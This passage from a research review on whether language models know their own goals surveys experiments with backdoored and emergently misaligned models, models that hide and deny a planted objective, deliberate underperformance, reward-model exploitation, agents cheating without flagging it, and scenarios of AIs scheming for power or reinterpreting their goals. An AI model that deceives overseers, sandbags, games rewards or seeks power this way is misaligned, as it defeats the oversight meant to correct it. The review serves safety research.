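This largely reconciles the positive and negative results. In the clearest success, *Looking Inward*, trained models predicted something short about a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such an answer already exists in some form in the activations while the model reads the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. But a tendency across many situations exists only in how the model responds to each case, and no single run of the network represents it. Training can therefore add only a stored association between a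 kind of question and a rate, which would explain why the gains were narrow.

They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their results does not fit it well. When a model saw the exact test items, it made a separate prediction for each one, and the researchers averaged the predictions. Each item is a single prompt that the model could simulate, yet the training did not reliably improve these predictions either. Blandfort and Pawar think the difficulty may be in averaging over random variation in the model's answers. They propose testing whether a simple classifier can predict a model's rates from its activations. If the classifier can, the model has the information but fails to report it.

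The choice of comparison also matters. When Song and colleagues used near-twins, and Blandfort and Pawar used questions about AI agents in general, the self-prediction advantage disappeared or became very small. The positive results all come from comparisons with models that may just be poor guides to the target. A decisive experiment would be to train both a model and its near-twin on the model's record of short answers, then test which predicts the model better. If the near-twin did equally well, similarity between predictor and target would explain the advantage in *Looking Inward*.

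### Forecasting a long run

An agent's goals matter most when it acts over many steps, and they should also make the outcome of those steps easier to predict. If the assistant knows that it is trying to book a train, it could predict that the conversation will end with a booking, whatever the user says along the way, without simulating every message. Predicting such outcomes correctly would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than predicting the second letter of a word.

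The agentic evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* do not test this well. At the airline desk, the model works under a policy of about 1,300 words and deals with a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids. A run can last 40 steps, but the model has to make its prediction from the opening state, before the customer has argued or the booking system has returned anything. Its predictions of policy violations correlated with the measured rates at only 0.11, which could reflect the difficulty of forecasting the conversation rather than ignorance of its own tendencies. That figure also rests on just seven conditions per model, and it comes from the evaluation with the highest model-specific share.

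Predictions also could not be scored for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which never took the harmful action in any of the workplace scenarios and so left no variation to predict. The study could not establish whether they would behave equally well at work or had recognised the scenarios as tests. Other models behaved harmfully at rates of up to 85 per cent in a scenario where the model could let someone die. They saw all the instructions and emails before making their predictions there, but still put their own rate of harmful behaviour at or near 0. The best prediction method on these scenarios was to have another model write new situations from a short description and observe what the target model did in them, which gave a correlation of 0.56.

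For the airline desk, researchers could pause a run halfway and ask the model how the run will end, then give a near-twin and an unrelated model the same transcript and question. They could also continue the run several times from that point, with customers who argue differently. A model that knows its goal should predict which outcomes stay the same across those continuations.

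## Models trained to have a goal they were never told about

The travel company can check its assistant's forecasts by waiting to see what the assistant does, but it can't check an answer about the assistant's goal this way, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on examples that all show some tendency or aim but never mention it. They then ask the model about itself and compare its answer with the tendency or aim they trained into it.

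In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to prefer gambles to safe options, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $50. None of the training examples described this as taking risks. When the researchers asked the models to describe themselves, without showing them any choices, the models called themselves bold or risk-taking. Other models, trained to write insecure code, listed this among their limitations and sometimes named the security flaws. Nobody had trained any of these models to describe itself. Owain Evans, who worked on the paper, explained the results in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

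### A game with a secret word

A taste for gambles doesn't aim at any particular outcome, so it isn't a goal in the sense of section 1. Betley and colleagues came closer to training a goal into a model with a game called Make Me Say. The model has to get someone who doesn't know they are playing to say a secret word. It may not say the word first or reveal what it is doing. The word was "ring" in some conditions and "bark" in others.

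To win, a model needs a strategy as well as a goal. It might get someone to say "bark", for example, by asking what their dog does when a stranger comes to the door or, if they have no dog, how they tell a birch from an oak. Filan notes that the training conversations leave out the message in which the person says the word. The model is therefore trained only on examples of the strategy, and has to infer the outcome that the conversations were leading to.

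A model could describe its strategy correctly and still miss its goal. For example, it could say truthfully that it likes asking people about their dogs, without recognizing that it asks about both dogs and trees to get people to say "bark". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reuses the game with Gemma 2 27B. After a conversation, the researchers tell the model the rules and ask it to guess the target word. If the conversation is still in its context, the model could work out the word from its own questions, as any reader could, so asking in a fresh conversation would be a stricter test.

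Even if the model correctly names its goal of getting the user to say "bark", that wouldn't show that it plans how to reach it. It might choose each question by how likely the reply is to contain the word, or it might just have a habit of chatting about dogs and trees. An experimenter could test this by having the model talk to someone who has already said "bark". A model with only the habit would keep bringing up dogs and trees, but a planner would have no further reason to.

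### What the training examples give away

Evans concedes that an outside observer, in this case another model reading the training examples, could easily see that someone who always gambles is a risk-taker. He and his colleagues ran one experiment that might have shown whether the fine-tuned models knew more than that, but he calls the results equivocal and says it is still unknown whether the models introspect.

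A model may also learn the pattern in its examples without connecting it to itself. The risk-taking models described "my friend Alice", about whom they knew nothing, as a risk-taker too. When the researchers added examples of Alice making cautious choices, the models described only themselves as risk-taking. Filan was not convinced that this shows self-knowledge. A model could learn that "you" goes with gambles and "Alice" with caution, just as it could learn to gamble when a prompt mentions red and play safe when it mentions blue. Evans largely agrees. He thinks the model learns a hidden pattern in the examples during fine-tuning and can often put it into words. In an earlier study, models trained on pairs of numbers such as 2 and 4 or 3 and 6 could sometimes write down the function that connects them.

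Betley and colleagues' most careful control involved backdoors, which are changes in behaviour triggered by an unrelated feature of the prompt. One model took risks if the user began with a greeting and avoided them otherwise. The control models had nearly the same training examples, but the greetings appeared at random and so did not predict the choices. The researchers asked both kinds of model whether their behaviour depended on an apparently incidental feature of the prompt, and measured the probability of "yes". Averaged over several training runs, the models with a backdoor gave "yes" a higher probability than the controls did. But Filan read the difference as small, and the controls often said yes too. Evans adds that results varied between runs and might not hold if the researchers worded the question differently.

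The models that wrote insecure code gave the most surprising self-report. When the researchers asked them to rate how well aligned they were with human values, from 0 to 100, they rated themselves well below the original GPT-4 model. Jan Betley wondered whether they were really misaligned, so he asked them questions unrelated to code. Some of their replies praised tyrants or gave dangerous advice. He and his colleagues later called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad habit had made a model broadly harmful. The self-report had pointed to a problem that the researchers had not yet measured. Evans was sceptical at first, so the training examples had not made the misalignment obvious to him. One could test whether the models knew more than the examples reveal by showing the insecure code to another model and asking it how a model trained on that code would behave.

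### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such ratings change back when the behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then tried to repair each model by fine-tuning it again on correct answers or secure code.

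They scored the models from 0 to 1 in three ways. For harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, generated ten replies to each and counted only the worst. For intentions, they asked each model what it would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, such as when its actions might harm someone as a side effect. For the self-rating, they averaged the scores from four ways of asking whether the model was harmful. In one of these, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

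| Average of three model sizes | Wrong trivia | Wrong trivia, then repaired | Insecure code | Insecure code, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and 0 for harmful intentions. Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. That is high, but the 15 versions come from only three original models, so they are not 15 independent tests.

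The repaired trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14, while their replies still scored 0.43. Most of this gap comes from the two smaller models, since the full-sized model's replies fell to 0.18. The self-ratings alone would have suggested that the smaller models had recovered. The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Only a model's worst reply counts, so a model that gives one harmful reply in ten scores high for harmfulness, even though it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless.

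Vaugrante and colleagues caution that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to call themselves misaligned as a learned behaviour, without any introspection. For instance, training on wrong answers might have made a model take on a malicious character, and the models' original training text contains many villains who describe themselves as villains. The model would then rate itself as that character would. The rating would be correct for as long as the model stayed in character, even if the model never examined its own behaviour. One could check this by telling the original model to play a villain and seeing whether it gives the same ratings.

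This explanation works less well for the secret word. Playing a villain, or any other familiar character, would not lead a model to say that it wants people to say "bark". Such an arbitrary planted goal is therefore a better test of self-knowledge than a model's rating of its own harmfulness.

### Training a model to admit its objective

The models in these experiments had no particular reason to hide anything, but in *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied models that did. They gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a second, hidden objective and told it to keep that objective strictly confidential. In one task, the user wanted to book flights for conference visitors, and the hidden objective was to book only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. In another, the model had to send the user's location to an outside email address while planning a day trip. When they asked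 GPT-4.1 afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one.

Li and colleagues then used a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They made two short conversations from each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model answers correctly and says yes when the user asks if the answer was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and then admits it. None of the 770 conversations mentions hidden objectives. The model learns to make the mistakes as well as to admit them.

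To score the results, Li and colleagues combined two measures. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admits it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4.1's F1 score for admitting its hidden objective rose from 0 before the training to 0.98 after it. A model that admits its objective in 19 runs out of 20 and makes no false admissions would score about 0.97. False admissions occurred in 0 to 1 per cent of runs without a hidden objective. In further questioning, the trained model revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. When the researchers also gave the trained model an innocent objective to use as a cover story, it revealed as much as before in three of the four tasks. The training did not make the model less likely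 to carry out the hidden objective.

Two variations suggest that the training mainly affects honesty. When the model learned only to admit errors that the researchers had written for it, without learning to make them, it revealed no details of its objectives on any task. The other variation used very hard questions on which the model consistently believed the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false largely removed the effect, while training it to call the answer true, as it believed, restored much of it. The model apparently has to practise saying what it believes, whether or not the belief is right.

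The training may also have led to the admissions by making the model less obedient, since admitting the objective meant disobeying an instruction. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61 per cent of the time after the training, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think this probably contributes but is unlikely to be the main cause.

The experiment shows little about whether a model can discover a goal, because each hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, and anyone who could read them could have reported it. Li and colleagues in effect tested an outside observer by giving the original model's transcripts to the trained model and questioning the trained model instead. It detected hidden objectives almost as well, though it revealed fewer details. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to objectives that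 a model acquires in training, and that the method can help only if a model can put its objective into words.

### One adapter for many models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a single add-on that would make any fine-tuned version of a model describe the goals and habits it had learned from fine-tuning. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own planted behaviour. One version downplayed fire risks, another kept mentioning tidal pools, and another added errors when asked to fix spelling.

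Each version consists of the original model *M* and a small adapter Δᵢ that contains the planted behaviour *bᵢ*. The researchers added a second adapter *A*, the same for every version, and trained it to minimise

average of −ln P(description of *bᵢ* | question, *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

During this training, *M* and Δᵢ stay fixed and only *A* changes. The questions are general, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Since the same question can have hundreds of different right answers, *A* can't simply store one. The information that distinguishes the model that downplays fire risks from the one that mentions tidal pools has to come from Δᵢ. In a second stage, the researchers trained *A* on pairs of better and worse descriptions to discourage it from making up behaviours.

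This design makes the reports depend on what fine-tuning did to the model, but not necessarily on the part that produces the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic throughout a model's activations, and *A* might learn to read those traces instead. Shenoy and colleagues tried to prevent this, for example by mixing ordinary conversations into the training examples and removing explicit mentions of the behaviour. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense of access to facts that the training data don't contain.

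The researchers think the adapter mostly brings out information the models already have. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. The list is the same for every version of the model, so it can't contain the answer for any particular one.

They tested the adapter on models that other researchers had built, often by quite different methods:

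- **AuditBench** contains 56 models with concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and its creators trained the models to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per model. Asked directly, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least once.
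- **Nine models with a secret code** comply with harmful requests if both the request and the reply are encrypted. With five guesses per model, the method succeeded 57.8 per cent of the time. The models reported that they complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.
- **Two models that underperform on purpose** had defeated ten other detection methods. With the adapter, they claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of replies, but so did comparable models without this behaviour in 15.8 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one such claim would raise a 50 per cent suspicion only to about 68 per cent.

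The most relevant test for goals used a model with 52 planted habits that all served one purpose. The model had learned in training to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's replies, and to conceal this. It admitted to two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that its training had not directly taught. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores.

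This may be because Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, not an overall purpose. The model may also represent its purpose in a way that the adapter can't read. Or it may have no such representation, only many separate habits that the same reward model scores highly. The habit it picked up without direct training is some evidence against this last possibility, because a purpose would explain that habit better than a list of memorised ones. But the model could also have picked it up just because it resembles the trained habits.

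Section 4 raised the difficulty that a model might notice a newly added goal but miss one that was part of its normal activity. With the adapter, a model can report a behaviour that was there all along, but it does so much less often. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22 to 26 per cent of replies. When the behaviour was already present in the original model on which they trained the adapter, the figure was only 8 to 10 per cent, compared with 0 without an adapter.

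### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapter often makes models report behaviours they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured how serious this problem is by applying an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They collected five answers to each of 100 questions and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer described the right behaviour. This standard is generous because, if each answer independently had a 20 per cent chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

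Even so, the hit rates ranged from 100 per cent to 0. The adapter always detected a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies but never detected one that answered entirely in French when a certain code appeared in the prompt. Overall, 59 per cent of the answers confidently described a behaviour the model did not have, and for the model that switched to French, the figure was at least 99 per cent. An auditor could not tell these wrong answers from the correct ones by how confident they sounded.

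Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its own fine-tuning examples with its activations on ordinary prompts to find a direction for the planted behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself, and to make the model describe the behaviour instead of acting it out. This is somewhat like concept injection, but the concept comes from the model's own fine-tuning. The average hit rate rose from 39 to 66 per cent, and wrong behaviours fell to 29 per cent of answers.

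The direction comes from the fine-tuning examples, so the adapter might just repeat what is in them. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and made an adapter for each. At the first two points, the second more than halfway through training, the model had learned to switch to French only partly or not at all, and the hit rate was at most 8 per cent. Once the model had mostly learned to switch, the hit rate jumped above 50 per cent. The examples were the same throughout, so the reports must depend on what the model had learned.

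The method still requires the fine-tuning examples, and an auditor who has those can often spot the behaviour by reading them. The reports would be more useful if they described behaviour that the examples don't show. One model was trained only to answer trivia questions wrongly, but under some system prompts it also gave false answers to other kinds of question. With the adapter, it often said that it generally tends to say untrue things. An automated judge counted many reports of this kind across three such models, but independent raters accepted only about 30 per cent of them.

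### Whether behaviour and self-description change together

Fine-tuning might make a model steer people towards "bark" and separately teach it to say that it does this. That would be a case of the causal bypassing described in section 6.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson et al.) provides some evidence that learning a behaviour doesn't automatically bring a correct description of it. Qwen3-32B learned to choose long before it could report the weights behind its choices, although it could have learned to report them later by a separate route. The smaller models are clearer evidence. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

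Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether choosing and reporting share a cause by switching off parts of the adapter that holds a character's preferences. The adapter consists of many matrices, or blocks of learned numbers. They ranked the matrices by how much each contributed to choosing, switched off all but the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reporting remained. They then ranked the matrices by their contribution to reporting and measured the effect on choosing. In models that reported accurately, preserving a given share of the effect took only one-eighth to one-twelfth as many matrices as in models that reported badly. So, at least in the accurate models, the matrices that matter most for choosing also produce much of the adapter's effect on reporting. Even matrices picked at random preserved more of the effect in those models, which suggests that the two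 tasks share weights quite broadly.

Researchers can look for a shared cause without knowing whether the report is true, or even understanding it. To apply the same idea to the secret word, they would find the parts of the model that matter most for steering the conversation, switch them off and ask the model what it is trying to get people to say. If it still answered "bark", its answer would come from a stored description. If it could no longer answer, but could still answer other questions about itself, its earlier answer probably depended on the goal. This would be harder than with Atkinson and colleagues' characters, because steering a conversation takes many steps, while choosing between two fridges takes one.

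### Not knowing a goal and not saying it

Suppose the travel company hires a contractor to fine-tune its assistant, and later suspects that the contractor planted the goal of selling train tickets. The company asks the assistant, which denies having this goal. There are three possible explanations for the denial: the assistant doesn't have the goal, it has the goal but can't report it, or it could report the goal but doesn't.

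GPT-4.1 in Li and colleagues' experiment could have reported its objective, because the objective was in its instructions and the model was acting on it. Atkinson and colleagues' smaller models probably couldn't report their planted weights, since they gave the wrong numbers when asked and nobody had given them a reason to hide the right ones. Training in honesty would help GPT-4.1 but do little for the smaller models. Fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour, as in section 7, might help, but they would then learn their goals from the company's data.

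The company could therefore start with self-report fine-tuning, which teaches the assistant nothing about trains. If the assistant then says that it is trying to sell train tickets, and a copy without the contractor's fine-tuning doesn't say this after the same training, the assistant very likely had the information before the self-report training. The company needs the copy for comparison because introspection adapters often make models report behaviours they don't have. If the assistant still denies the goal, the company has learned much less, because the training may have failed to make the assistant honest about this subject.

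The company could then try an introspection adapter. A correct report would show that fine-tuning had left information about the goal somewhere in the assistant. It wouldn't show that the assistant could have reported the goal without the adapter, which may have learned to read traces that the assistant doesn't otherwise use. The adapter might also produce only a list of habits, such as recommending hotels near stations and mentioning timetables, as it did for the model that exploited its reward model. The company would then have to work out what the habits have in common, tell the assistant in a test conversation that the trains are cancelled, and see whether the habits stop.

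## An AI that is wrong about its own goals

An assistant that denies having a goal may be honest and still be wrong. So far, the travel company's assistant has only made suggestions to customers. Before letting it change bookings, the company's engineers give a copy that power in a simulated booking system. The copy moves everyone it can from planes to trains. The engineers then ask the original, which has never had this power, whether it would overrule a customer. It says it would not, and as far as anyone can tell it isn't lying.

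*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (Pan, 2025) calls a system like this unknowingly misaligned. Pan defines an AI as misaligned if it acts in a fairly coherent, goal-directed way across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. It is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will behave egregiously, and less confident about the goals behind that behaviour. Pan's example is a model that works as a helpful assistant until people hand over AI safety research to it, and then tries to take control. The definition requires the overseers to be more confident than the system, so the travel assistant meets it only because the engineers ran their simulation.

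Pan uses "goal" in the behavioural sense of section 1, and "know" in a similar way. To know its own alignment, a system has to predict its future behaviour.

### Why a system might not foresee its conduct

A deployed system meets many situations that it could not have anticipated. Even if it thinks of one in advance, it may be unable to tell what it would do until it is there. What it encounters before then may also change its tendencies. Pan gives several examples. If developers filter stories about AI takeovers out of the training text, a model may never consider taking over until it meets an obvious opportunity. A model might act differently after doing a lot of philosophy, or after learning how people have treated AIs. Someone may have trained it to serve them secretly once it reads a password, and it may not know this until it reads the password.

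Owain Evans has produced something close to the password case, in experiments that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises. He trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the subject had nothing to do with food. Such a model could describe its usual behaviour correctly but leave out that mentions of the sea make it misaligned.

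Better introspection would help with some of Pan's examples but not others. The travel assistant could in principle detect an internal representation of passengers on trains if that representation already guides its choices. But an agent cannot yet detect a goal that will form only after months of reflection.

### The estimate of 4.5 per cent

Pan estimates how often a misaligned system would be in this position by multiplying the probabilities of three conditions:

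0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045

| Condition | Pan's estimate | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low introspection: the system can't learn its values through privileged access to its internal states | 25% | 2.25% | 9% |
| Low reflection: it can't infer them from its past behaviour or by thinking about future situations | 30% | 2.25% | 9% |
| Differential goals research: it can't find them by running extensive experiments on itself, but humans can | 60% | 2.25% | 7.5% (the condition can't exceed 100%) |

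Halving all three gives about 0.6 per cent. Doubling the first two and making the third certain gives 30 per cent.

Multiplying the estimates is correct only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, the 30 per cent should be the probability of low reflection among systems that already have low introspection, and the 60 per cent should be the probability of the third condition among systems that have both. A system that is bad at introspection is probably bad at reflection too. If that raised the 30 per cent to 60, the result would double to 9 per cent. But Pan also notes that if a system's goals are hard for it to find, perhaps because they are a tangle of separate drives, humans will probably struggle to find them too. If that lowered the last number from 60 to 30 per cent, the result would be 4.5 per cent again. If Pan's three estimates are instead kept as the overall probability of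 each condition, dependence between the conditions could put the answer anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent.

The third condition requires both that the system fail and that humans succeed. Without the requirement that humans succeed, the probability that a misaligned system doesn't know its goals is somewhat higher, up to 7.5 per cent on Pan's numbers.

Pan calls these very quick guesses, and 25 per cent for low introspection looks too small for current models. Pan points out that models which introspect successfully have often been trained to do so, and the models in section 7 predicted their own tendencies poorly. Based on those results, someone might put low introspection at 75 per cent, which would raise the answer to 13.5 per cent. But Pan's estimate is for misaligned systems in the near future, which may be better at introspection, and Pan expects a higher figure for weaker systems.

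Pan argues that a system that doesn't know its goals could still scheme, in the sense of behaving well now to gain power later, if it merely suspected that it had long-term goals. Being trusted and deployed would help it if the suspicion turned out to be right, and it would lose little otherwise. Similarly, someone who isn't sure whether she wants children might freeze her eggs. Such a system might also be harder to catch. A lie detector finds nothing when the speaker believes what it is saying, and honesty training, which worked on the hidden objectives in section 8, can't get a system to reveal a goal it doesn't know about. The training could, however, get it to reveal its suspicion.

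### What one bad act reveals

Pan thinks it is plausible that a system would discover its goals the first time it did something bad, but doubts that this would always happen, partly because one instance of a model may have no memory of what another did. Studying its own record may not help the system either, because the write-ups it would read may not make clear what it did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs quite often cheat when they work on very difficult tasks for a long time, and that their output doesn't make this clear. AIs that continue the same project typically don't flag the cheating, probably in part because they believe the earlier write-ups.

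If the agent did notice itself cheating, this would be only weak evidence of a goal that would lead it to seize power, because agents often cheat for other reasons. Take an agent that gives a probability of 10 per cent to having such a goal. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that agents with the goal cheat on half of all very hard tasks, and agents without it cheat on 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, catching itself cheating on one of these tasks raises the probability only to about 12 per cent. An act ten times as likely with the goal as without it would raise the probability to about 53 per cent.

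Developers can weaken the evidence further through inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that it may do a particular bad thing and that doing it doesn't make it misaligned. Pan expects that a model trained extensively this way would get little strong evidence from its own misconduct until it could reflect on its prompts and training and reject them.

A bad act can also come from a false belief. In two sets of incidents that Pan discusses, Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during tests of their hacking ability. The agents sometimes appeared to think that parts of their environment were simulated, including the people they were attacking. People disagree over whether this makes the agents misaligned, and Anthropic regards the incidents it reported as closer to a problem with the harness and operations. The agent pressing against the wall in section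 2 was ambiguous in the same way, but here researchers could resolve the ambiguity fairly easily by giving the agent convincing evidence that the target is real and seeing whether it stops.

Even consistent bad behaviour may not be evidence of ambitious goals. OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks. On Redwood Research's blog, Pan calls this covert underperformance concerning but thinks ambitious goals are unlikely to be the cause.

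### An assistant that reasons about its goals

A system might also reach conclusions about its goals by thinking about them. Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain, described how this could happen in a scenario from September 2025. He imagines an assistant called SuperClaude that is helpful, harmless and honest, and he assumes it has no hidden aims. It is good at long projects and has a modest long-term memory.

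SuperClaude divides a project into subgoals. Whenever it finishes one, it checks what the subgoal was for, and the chain of reasons normally ends with the user's request. But the same check can lead it to consider why it follows users' requests at all. Its developers trained it to do so, and the reason is only implicit in its weights, so SuperClaude has to work it out.

SuperClaude may conclude that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its developers intended. Or it may decide that "helpfulness" has only meant acting on earlier text in its context, which it could write for itself without any humans. It may decide that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd's follow-up, *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), adds that it might notice that few of the beings it could help are human. All of these conclusions fit its behaviour in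 training about equally well, just as the coin and the exit both fitted ten runs to the right. They imply different actions when SuperClaude imagines situations far from its training, such as running the world. If it has a memory, it could carry a conclusion from one long session into all its later work.

There is little evidence on whether this would happen. In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment that directly tested how reasoning about its goals affects a model. He tried it in one conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, supplying much of the reasoning himself through questions. The model could follow the arguments and produce many of them, though it needed a lot of prodding. It also expressed an interest, partly unprompted, in stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. The conversation doesn't show that such arguments would change what a model does.

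SuperClaude may see no reason to question its instructions. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee gains nothing by questioning that goal, because if it changes its mind, it won't fetch the coffee. Training on long tasks also penalises a model for dropping them. Herd answers that any goals a network learns will be imprecise, and that a system can't pursue an imprecise goal well without working out what the goal is. He also expects training to suppress changes of goal only to the extent that they occur during training.

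Another reply to Herd is that reasoning about a goal doesn't have to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty, and training may have fixed instruction-following just as firmly. This is a good argument that SuperClaude wouldn't abandon instructions altogether. It is less convincing as an argument that SuperClaude wouldn't reinterpret them, since a thirsty person can still decide what counts as a drink.

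### Discovering a goal and adopting one

SuperClaude discovers a goal if that goal already guided its choices before it began to reason, and adopts one if the reasoning changes which goal guides them. In either case it may say it has realised what it really wants, so we can't tell from that statement which one happened.

To find out whether SuperClaude discovered the goal it announced or adopted it while reasoning, developers could test a copy saved before the reasoning. They would put the copy in a situation where the announced goal and the intended one require different actions, and give it no room to think about its goals. If the copy already acts on the announced goal in most runs, SuperClaude discovered the goal. If only the version that did the reasoning acts this way, it adopted the goal. Developers could also give fresh copies different arguments to think through. An adopted goal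 should vary with the argument, whereas a goal that was already there should appear after most of them.

Some cases may be neither. Herd doubts that anyone knows what it means for a messy system, such as a language-model agent or a human being, to have a "true goal". SuperClaude's training may not have fully determined its goal, in which case its reasoning settled a question that had no answer before. If identical copies reached different conclusions from the same argument, that would suggest the goal had been undetermined.

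The distinction matters less under Pan's definition, which counts what a system will do, even after a lot of philosophy. Under this definition, SuperClaude is misaligned today if nearly every copy of it would eventually adopt some terrible goal. This definition is more useful to a company deciding whether to release SuperClaude. But a goal in the stronger sense of section 1 requires a representation that guides the system's choices. If SuperClaude has no such representation yet, it is right to report that it doesn't have the terrible goal, although it would be wrong to predict that it never will.

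Both scenarios also assume a single system with one set of goals. A commenter on Pan's post questions this, because a model can play many characters, or personas, and each may be coherent in its own contexts. The helpful persona might introspect well on its own state but know little about the others that a long conversation could bring out. Pan agrees, and a footnote to the post suggests asking instead whether patterns in the weights will contain information about other patterns that are likely to take control later. On this view, the assistant in Evans's experiment isn't wrong about its own goals but doesn't know how the model changes when somebody mentions the sea.

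### Telling a system what its goals appear to be

If overseers know something about a system's goals that the system doesn't, they have to decide whether to tell it. They could name the goal in its instructions and include their evidence, or first discuss it with a few isolated copies. To keep the system uninformed, they would have to withhold the logs of its misbehaviour, limit its memory and stop it from reflecting at length.

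Pan gives two reasons against telling the AI its real goal. An AI that knows its goal might pursue it more consistently, which would make it more dangerous. It would also know that its overseers know the goal, so it would have less reason to keep pretending to be aligned and might do less useful work for them.

However, a system that knows what it wants could accept a deal that benefits both parties. Pan returned to this in April 2026 with a taxonomy of the barriers to trading with misaligned AIs. Some people might also think it right, as a matter of cooperation, to tell a system what it may come to want. And if the system is likely to find out soon anyway, keeping it uninformed adds little safety.

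Overseers can also be mistaken. Section 8 described tools that confidently reported behaviours a model didn't have. If the travel company wrongly told its assistant that the assistant secretly wanted everyone to travel by train, it might begin to act that way, and the diagnosis would have given it the goal. Even if the diagnosis were right, the assistant's later reports of that goal would be very weak evidence, since it could be repeating what it had read. So the company should collect the assistant's self-reports and self-predictions before telling it about the diagnosis. It could then tell some isolated copies about the suspected goal and others about an invented one, and compare how each group behaves.

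Herd considers going further and training a system to reach the right conclusions about its goals. The training would include difficult cases, such as a persuasive argument that its real goal isn't to be a helpful assistant. If the arguments on each side are about equally strong, this training might settle the question. But if the training contradicts most of the system's other training, it amounts to a lie. Herd imagines developers who train a system to reason well and seek power ruthlessly, and then train it to say that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. He expects the system to work out that it has been mistaken about itself.

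A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* objected that Anthropic had apparently already trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like these, and that the model became more aware of being tested. Herd accepted the point and called it really bad news for alignment. If a model recognises the hard cases as tests, it may learn what to say when it is being tested.

### Reports of desires as evidence

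Whether anyone owes an AI the truth about its goals depends partly on its moral status. Something has moral status if it deserves consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog does, and having desires may be one basis for it. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes a way to make a model's statements about its desires count as evidence. Perez and Long did not think such statements from the models of the time counted. When one of those models wrote that it wanted a glass of water, it was probably imitating people or producing whatever its human raters had rewarded.

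They propose training a model on many questions about itself that have checkable answers, such as whether it answers more accurately on one topic than another, or which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. The training should give it little chance to answer from outside information or from samples of its own output. They then test it on kinds of questions it has not seen. If it can correctly apply concepts such as "uncertainty" and "internal representation" to itself without practice on each one, they hope it can do the same with "desire" and "pain", for which nobody knows the correct answers.

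They also propose a control. A second model gets training that is as similar as possible but needs no self-knowledge, so it might learn the average score on a school exam while the first learns its own score. Researchers then ask both whether they have desires:

ratio = P(yes | trained on questions about itself) / P(yes | control)

If the first model answers yes 40 per cent of the time and the control 20 per cent, the ratio is 2, and the difference may come from something the first model learned to detect in itself. A ratio near 1 would suggest that both are reproducing text from their training data.

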